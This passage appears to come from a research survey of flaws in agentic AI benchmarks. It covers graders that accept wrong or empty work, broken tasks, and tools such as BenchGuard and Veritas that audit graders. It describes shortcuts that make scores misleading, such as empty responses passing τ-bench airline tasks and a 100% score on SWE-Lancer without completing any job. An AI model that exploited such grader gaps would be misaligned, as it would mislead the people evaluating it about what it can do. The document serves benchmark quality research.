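Human reviewers have also discarded most of a set of tasks that people wrote. SWE-bench takes its programming tasks from problem reports on GitHub and grades solutions with the tests that programmers wrote for the original fix. According to Zhang and colleagues' paper on Veritas, 93 developers screened 1,699 of these tasks for OpenAI. They flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions, and discarded 68.3% in total. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified came from the rest.

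Reviewers kept about 32% of the SWE-bench tasks and 28% of SkillGenBench's candidates, so low acceptance rates are not limited to tasks written by models. The similar rates don't show that the two sets were equally good, because the reviewers applied different standards and the SWE-bench tasks came from programmers on GitHub who were fixing software rather than writing test questions.

A year after the screening, another team found that 26 of the 500 tasks still had tests that accepted wrong patches. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) reports that gaps in the tests made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure frontier models. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang et al., 2026) links this decision to contamination and to tests that still rejected correct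 solutions.

Zhu and colleagues based the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers two conditions, on problems like these. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that a pass from the grader shows that the agent succeeded. The checklist's items include clearing leftover data between tasks, keeping the answers where the agent can't reach them, supplying an automatic solver, and investigating odd results, such as an easy task that every agent fails.

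"Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks" applied its checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results. These counts don't show what share of the tasks was faulty, but some of the flaws had large effects on scores. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its random test inputs missed errors.

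An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Empty responses could pass because some tasks call for a refusal, which leaves the records unchanged.

Outside researchers have since corrected many τ-bench tasks. Zhang and colleagues cite *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, December 2025) among the works behind this cycle of audit and repair. As a rough indication of the extent, 8 of the 50 airline tasks and 9 of the 86 shop tasks on which Keren and colleagues tested TASTE's solver had needed major corrections.

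### Why the fault rates can't be compared directly

A single mistake in shared code can account for most of the faulty tasks an audit finds. *VerifierBench* excluded 45 of its 267 initial tasks (17%) because of confirmed faults in the original graders or answer keys. In 35 of them, the fault was that the program that read Terminal-Bench's test results counted skipped tests as passes. Two other Terminal-Bench tasks had separate faults. One grader treated a browser that failed to start as a successful check, and the other gave opposite verdicts when run repeatedly on the same test case.

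Of the other eight excluded tasks, five were function-calling tasks whose answer keys contradicted the rules on default arguments, and three were SWE-bench tasks whose graders could pass a patch that did nothing. Outside Terminal-Bench, the team excluded 8 of 230 tasks, or 3.5%. The 17% figure is right for the share of tasks that could give a wrong score, but it greatly overstates the number of separate mistakes in the benchmarks. In generated benchmarks too, one faulty template or prompt can spoil every task that a pipeline builds from it.

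Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, counted failed runs instead of tasks, using 150 published runs that five web and desktop benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two models judged every run from its screenshots and actions. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 runs, including all 74 on which the models disagreed.

| Judgement | Runs | Share | 95% confidence interval |
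|---|---|---|---|
| The agent really failed | 122 | 81.3% | |
| The grader rejected correct work | 16 | 10.7% | 6.7% to 16.6% |
| The task was broken | 7 | 4.7% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| The record did not settle it | 5 | 3.3% | 1.4% to 7.6% |

Five of the seven broken tasks came from AssistantBench, where agents searching the live web ran into dead search engines and tests meant to block bots. The other two came from OSWorld. One involved the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. WorkArena, which uses a business application that the benchmark controls, had no detected mistakes in 24 runs.

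The 4.7% is a share of failures, not the share of all tasks that are broken. Every run on an impossible task fails, so these tasks are more common among failures than in the benchmark. If 2 of 100 tasks were impossible and an agent solved half of the others, it would fail 51 tasks, and the 2 impossible ones would make up 3.9% of its failures. The sample also contained no recorded successes, so it can't show how often the graders passed bad work.

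### BenchGuard: comparing the parts of a task

A reviewer who reads the instruction and the grader separately can find nothing wrong with either and miss that they don't match. Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard to look for such mismatches. It gives a model the instruction, the reference solution, the grading script and a description of the environment together. In a single call, the model works out what the task requires, checks each part against the others, merges findings that one repair would fix, and cites the lines that support each finding. Ordinary code adds some fixed checks. In the version of Dana's task with two flights at $160, a model working this way could notice that her request allows either flight while the grader accepts only flight B.

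One audit began with ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped to validate. The benchmark's developers confirmed 12 defects. One instruction told the agent to analyse a file that the reference solution didn't use. Another asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for molecular structure. The grading script looked for drug names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instruction would fail.

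These 12 defects can't show what share of the benchmark's faults BenchGuard finds, because the audit itself discovered them. BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, allows a better test. Independent experts had already reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17, and Tu and colleagues split the revisions into 24 separate issues. They then had five models audit the same 50 tasks:

| Auditor | Expert issues matched exactly | Findings on the 50 tasks | Cost |
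|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 24 | 66 | $5.98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 102 | $1.92 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 | 114 | $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 43 | $2.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 58 | $3.64 |
| All five, pooled | 20 | 383 | $14.38 |

Tu and colleagues report the pooled result of 83.3% in their summary, which counts an issue as found if any of the five models found it. To get the same result, a benchmark team would have to go through all 383 findings, including duplicates. Requiring at least three models to agree would leave far fewer findings to read but would find only 11 of the 24 issues.

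In 21 of the 24 issues that the experts corrected, the instruction left out something the answer depended on, such as which statistical method to use or which genes to include. A reference solution always contains these details, so comparing it with the instruction is a natural way to find what is missing. The only issue that every model missed completely was an ambiguous phrase, "frequency ratio", which the experts had clarified.

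### Why these figures don't give a false-alarm rate

Calculating how often BenchGuard raises false alarms would require checking whether each finding is right. On ScienceAgentBench, Tu and colleagues report how many findings match a confirmed defect, but only for tasks that contain one. For Claude Opus 4.6, 58% of the 31 findings on those tasks matched at least partly. The rest could be false alarms or further defects. The calculation leaves out findings on the other 90 tasks, where a false-alarm rate would matter most.

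The BIXBench comparison has a similar gap, because a finding that matches no expert revision may still be correct. The experts missed problems too. All five models noticed that one reference solution drops two samples from the data, which the instruction doesn't mention, but the experts had not revised it. Agreement with the experts doesn't prove that a finding is useful either. For one question, they added a required number format even though the grader already accepted both formats.

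Tu and colleagues sorted the 272 findings that matched no expert revision. They rated 24 as strong possible inconsistencies and, after removing duplicates, were left with five separate problems. They placed the others in groups such as scoring warnings and minor clarifications, without deciding whether each one was correct. The whole pass took less than an hour, or about 13 seconds per finding, which is hardly enough time to make that decision. To measure false alarms, a team could have experts judge a random sample of findings, or run the audit on tasks that several independent reviews had found sound.

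Records of agents' work improved the audit in one benchmark but made little difference in the other. GPT-5.4 found 10 of the 12 ScienceAgentBench defects, instead of 7, when it also saw a program that an agent had written for the task. On BIXBench, where the models saw only short summaries of the agents' work, they together found 21 issues instead of 20, and two models did worse. BenchGuard has not been tried on tasks like Dana's. Tu and colleagues exclude open-ended conversation and leave interactive tool use to future work.

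### Veritas: confirming a fault by running it

Zhang and colleagues audited the official graders of existing benchmarks because they needed reliable graders to compare with the ones that Veritas writes. They counted a suspected grader fault as confirmed only after running a counterexample.

For most of the benchmarks, code makes the counterexamples by altering the reference solution. It removes a step or changes a value to produce a near miss, which the grader should reject. It also adds something harmless, such as an extra lookup, to produce an equivalent solution, which the grader should accept. In Agents' Last Exam, where each professional task has its own grading program, a model reads the program and writes the counterexamples.

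A second model then tries to refute each suspected fault, and any doubt counts against it. The numbers for Agents' Last Exam show how much this removes:

| Stage | Findings left |
|---|---|
| First model reports a suspected fault | 723 |
| The cited code exists | 715 |
| The second model can't refute it | 158 |
| The team runs a counterexample | 70 |
| The counterexample confirms the fault | 36 |

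Of the other 34 counterexamples, 2 refuted the finding, 1 didn't run, and 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks in the team's environment. The tests therefore confirmed the fault in 36 of the 38 cases that gave a clear result. This result is much firmer than BenchGuard's, but it applies only to findings that survived the second model and that someone could express as a concrete solution.

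The 36 confirmed findings affected 27 of the 82 tasks. Including findings that were neither confirmed nor refuted would raise this to 62 tasks. The true number could lie outside that range, since the second model may have dismissed real faults and the first may have missed others. One grader with a confirmed fault compared five totals but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". Another faulty grader accepted an analysis in which random numbers replaced the patients' survival times.

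Running the counterexample shows how the grader scores it, but someone still has to decide how the grader should have scored it. If the requirement itself is unclear, the result doesn't show whether the grader is wrong. The method also tests only the grader, so it would miss an instruction that omits Dana's booking number.

The audit covered six benchmarks in all:

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Confirmed faults |
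|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 tasks accept wrong work or reject correct work |
| τ²-bench, airline and banking | 146 | 33 accept a near miss; in 24 more, doing nothing passes the database check |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 give full marks to the reference patch with one block of changes missing |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 change their verdict on identical input; 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
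| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 accept work that breaks a requirement |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 39 | 3 accept work that breaks a requirement |

Zhang and colleagues list 66 tasks for Terminal-Bench and 70 for TB-Science, but they could test only about half of each set, mostly because the other tasks' reference solutions didn't pass in their environment. The table includes only the tasks they could test. On the 33 τ²-bench tasks in the second row, the grader caught only 53% of the near misses on average, so an agent that skipped one required step or got one value slightly wrong would pass about half the time.

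An agent can pass 24 τ²-bench tasks by doing nothing. All 24 are airline tasks whose reference solution changes no records, and on 23 of them the grader checks only the records. This flaw produces the 38% score for empty responses. The tasks lack a check that the agent explained the refusal.

Graders that people have checked tend to accept bad work, while the model-written graders in *VerifierBench* mostly erred by rejecting good work. Replacing hand-written graders with generated ones may therefore reduce the first kind of error but increase the second, and a single accuracy figure would not show the change.

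### Repeating the validation until a round finds nothing

*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark whose construction included repeated audits. In each of its 17 tasks, an agent must write a complete software project from a product description, starting with an empty folder. Language models derived the descriptions and hidden tests from existing open-source projects. An agent solves a task only if its project passes every hidden test.

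In each round of validation, a strong coding agent attempts the task under the same conditions as the agents that the benchmark will later test. Reviewers, which include models and the authors, then examine three things:

1. The record of the run: did the grader run every hidden test on the agent's final version?
2. The task's content: does the description state everything the tests check, and are the expected results independent of the agent's code?
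3. The strength of the tests: do they reject a working project after someone breaks one of its features, an empty project, and a project that takes a forbidden shortcut?

The reference project also has to pass. If a round finds any defects, the team fixes them and runs another. Once a round finds none, an author inspects the task.

Yang and colleagues report that one of the first 11 tasks needed a single round, nine needed two or three, and one needed four, so the first round found a defect in 10 of them. The defects included tests that accepted a project that broke a stated rule against reading or writing files, and a set of development tools that already contained the software the agent was supposed to write.

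This is still early stopping on pass, because the first clean round ends the process. Suppose a task has one defect and each round has a 70% chance of finding it. The defect then has a 30% chance of surviving. Requiring two clean rounds in a row would reduce that chance to 9% if the rounds missed defects independently. Each Zero2Repo round includes a new attempt by an agent, which should make its errors more independent than those of a model that rereads the same files. But rounds that use the same questions can still miss the same defect. Later audits of SWE-Bench Pro V2 found faults that repeated runs of the first audit had missed.

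Scores on the finished tasks suggest where to look for remaining faults. None of 18 combinations of model and harness solved a navigation task called NAVFILTER, although one passed 316 of the 320 hidden tests. The four tests it failed may be hard, or they may check something that the description doesn't make clear. Yang and colleagues have not traced individual test failures. They also give no count of validation rounds for NAVFILTER and five other later tasks.

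### What generation and review cost

| Work | Cost |
|---|---|
| TASTE, generating and hardening a task | about $2.50 a task |
| VeriGen, generating a task and its grader | about $1 a task |
| BenchGuard, audit by five models | about $0.29 a task |
| ToolBench-X, human review | 800 person-hours for 1,106 tasks, or about 43 minutes each |
| Zero2Repo, inspection by an author | one to two hours a task |

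These figures cover different work on different kinds of task, but human time is the larger expense. At $30 an hour, the ToolBench-X review would cost about $22 a task, nearly nine times the cost of TASTE's model calls. Tian and colleagues asked the reviewers to confirm that each task was clear, its tools ran, its answer was correct, the planned tool failure matched its label, and an agent could recover from that failure.

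The share of tasks that reviewers reject also affects the cost. SkillGenBench's reviewers inspected 3.6 candidates for every task they kept. If each inspection took 43 minutes, a finished task would need about 2.6 hours of review. That is much less than the eight or ten hours people have spent on some hand-written tasks, but far more than the generation cost alone suggests. A cheap automated audit before human review would save money if it removed many bad candidates and few good ones. BenchGuard's false-alarm rate is missing, so it is unclear how many good candidates its audit would remove.

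### Synthetic and hand-written tasks under one audit

None of these audits applies the same procedure to synthetic and hand-written tasks and compares the results. SkillGenBench's reviewers judged only generated candidates. Veritas and BenchGuard examined existing benchmarks without separating tasks by who wrote them. Keren and colleagues came closer by running TASTE's solver on both the hand-written τ²-bench tasks and their own. But they had independent labels only for the hand-written tasks, and in their own set they read only the 15 unsolved tasks.

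A study could directly compare hand-written and model-written tasks using τ²-bench and TASTE, which each have 278 tasks in the same three environments. Reviewers could check a mixture of the two without knowing which tasks a model wrote, and a program could run the same kinds of near-miss and equivalent solutions against every grader. The study would need about 140 tasks from each source to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between fault rates of 5% and 15%. It should use the hand-written tasks as first released, because the current versions have had years of outside corrections that newly generated tasks have not.
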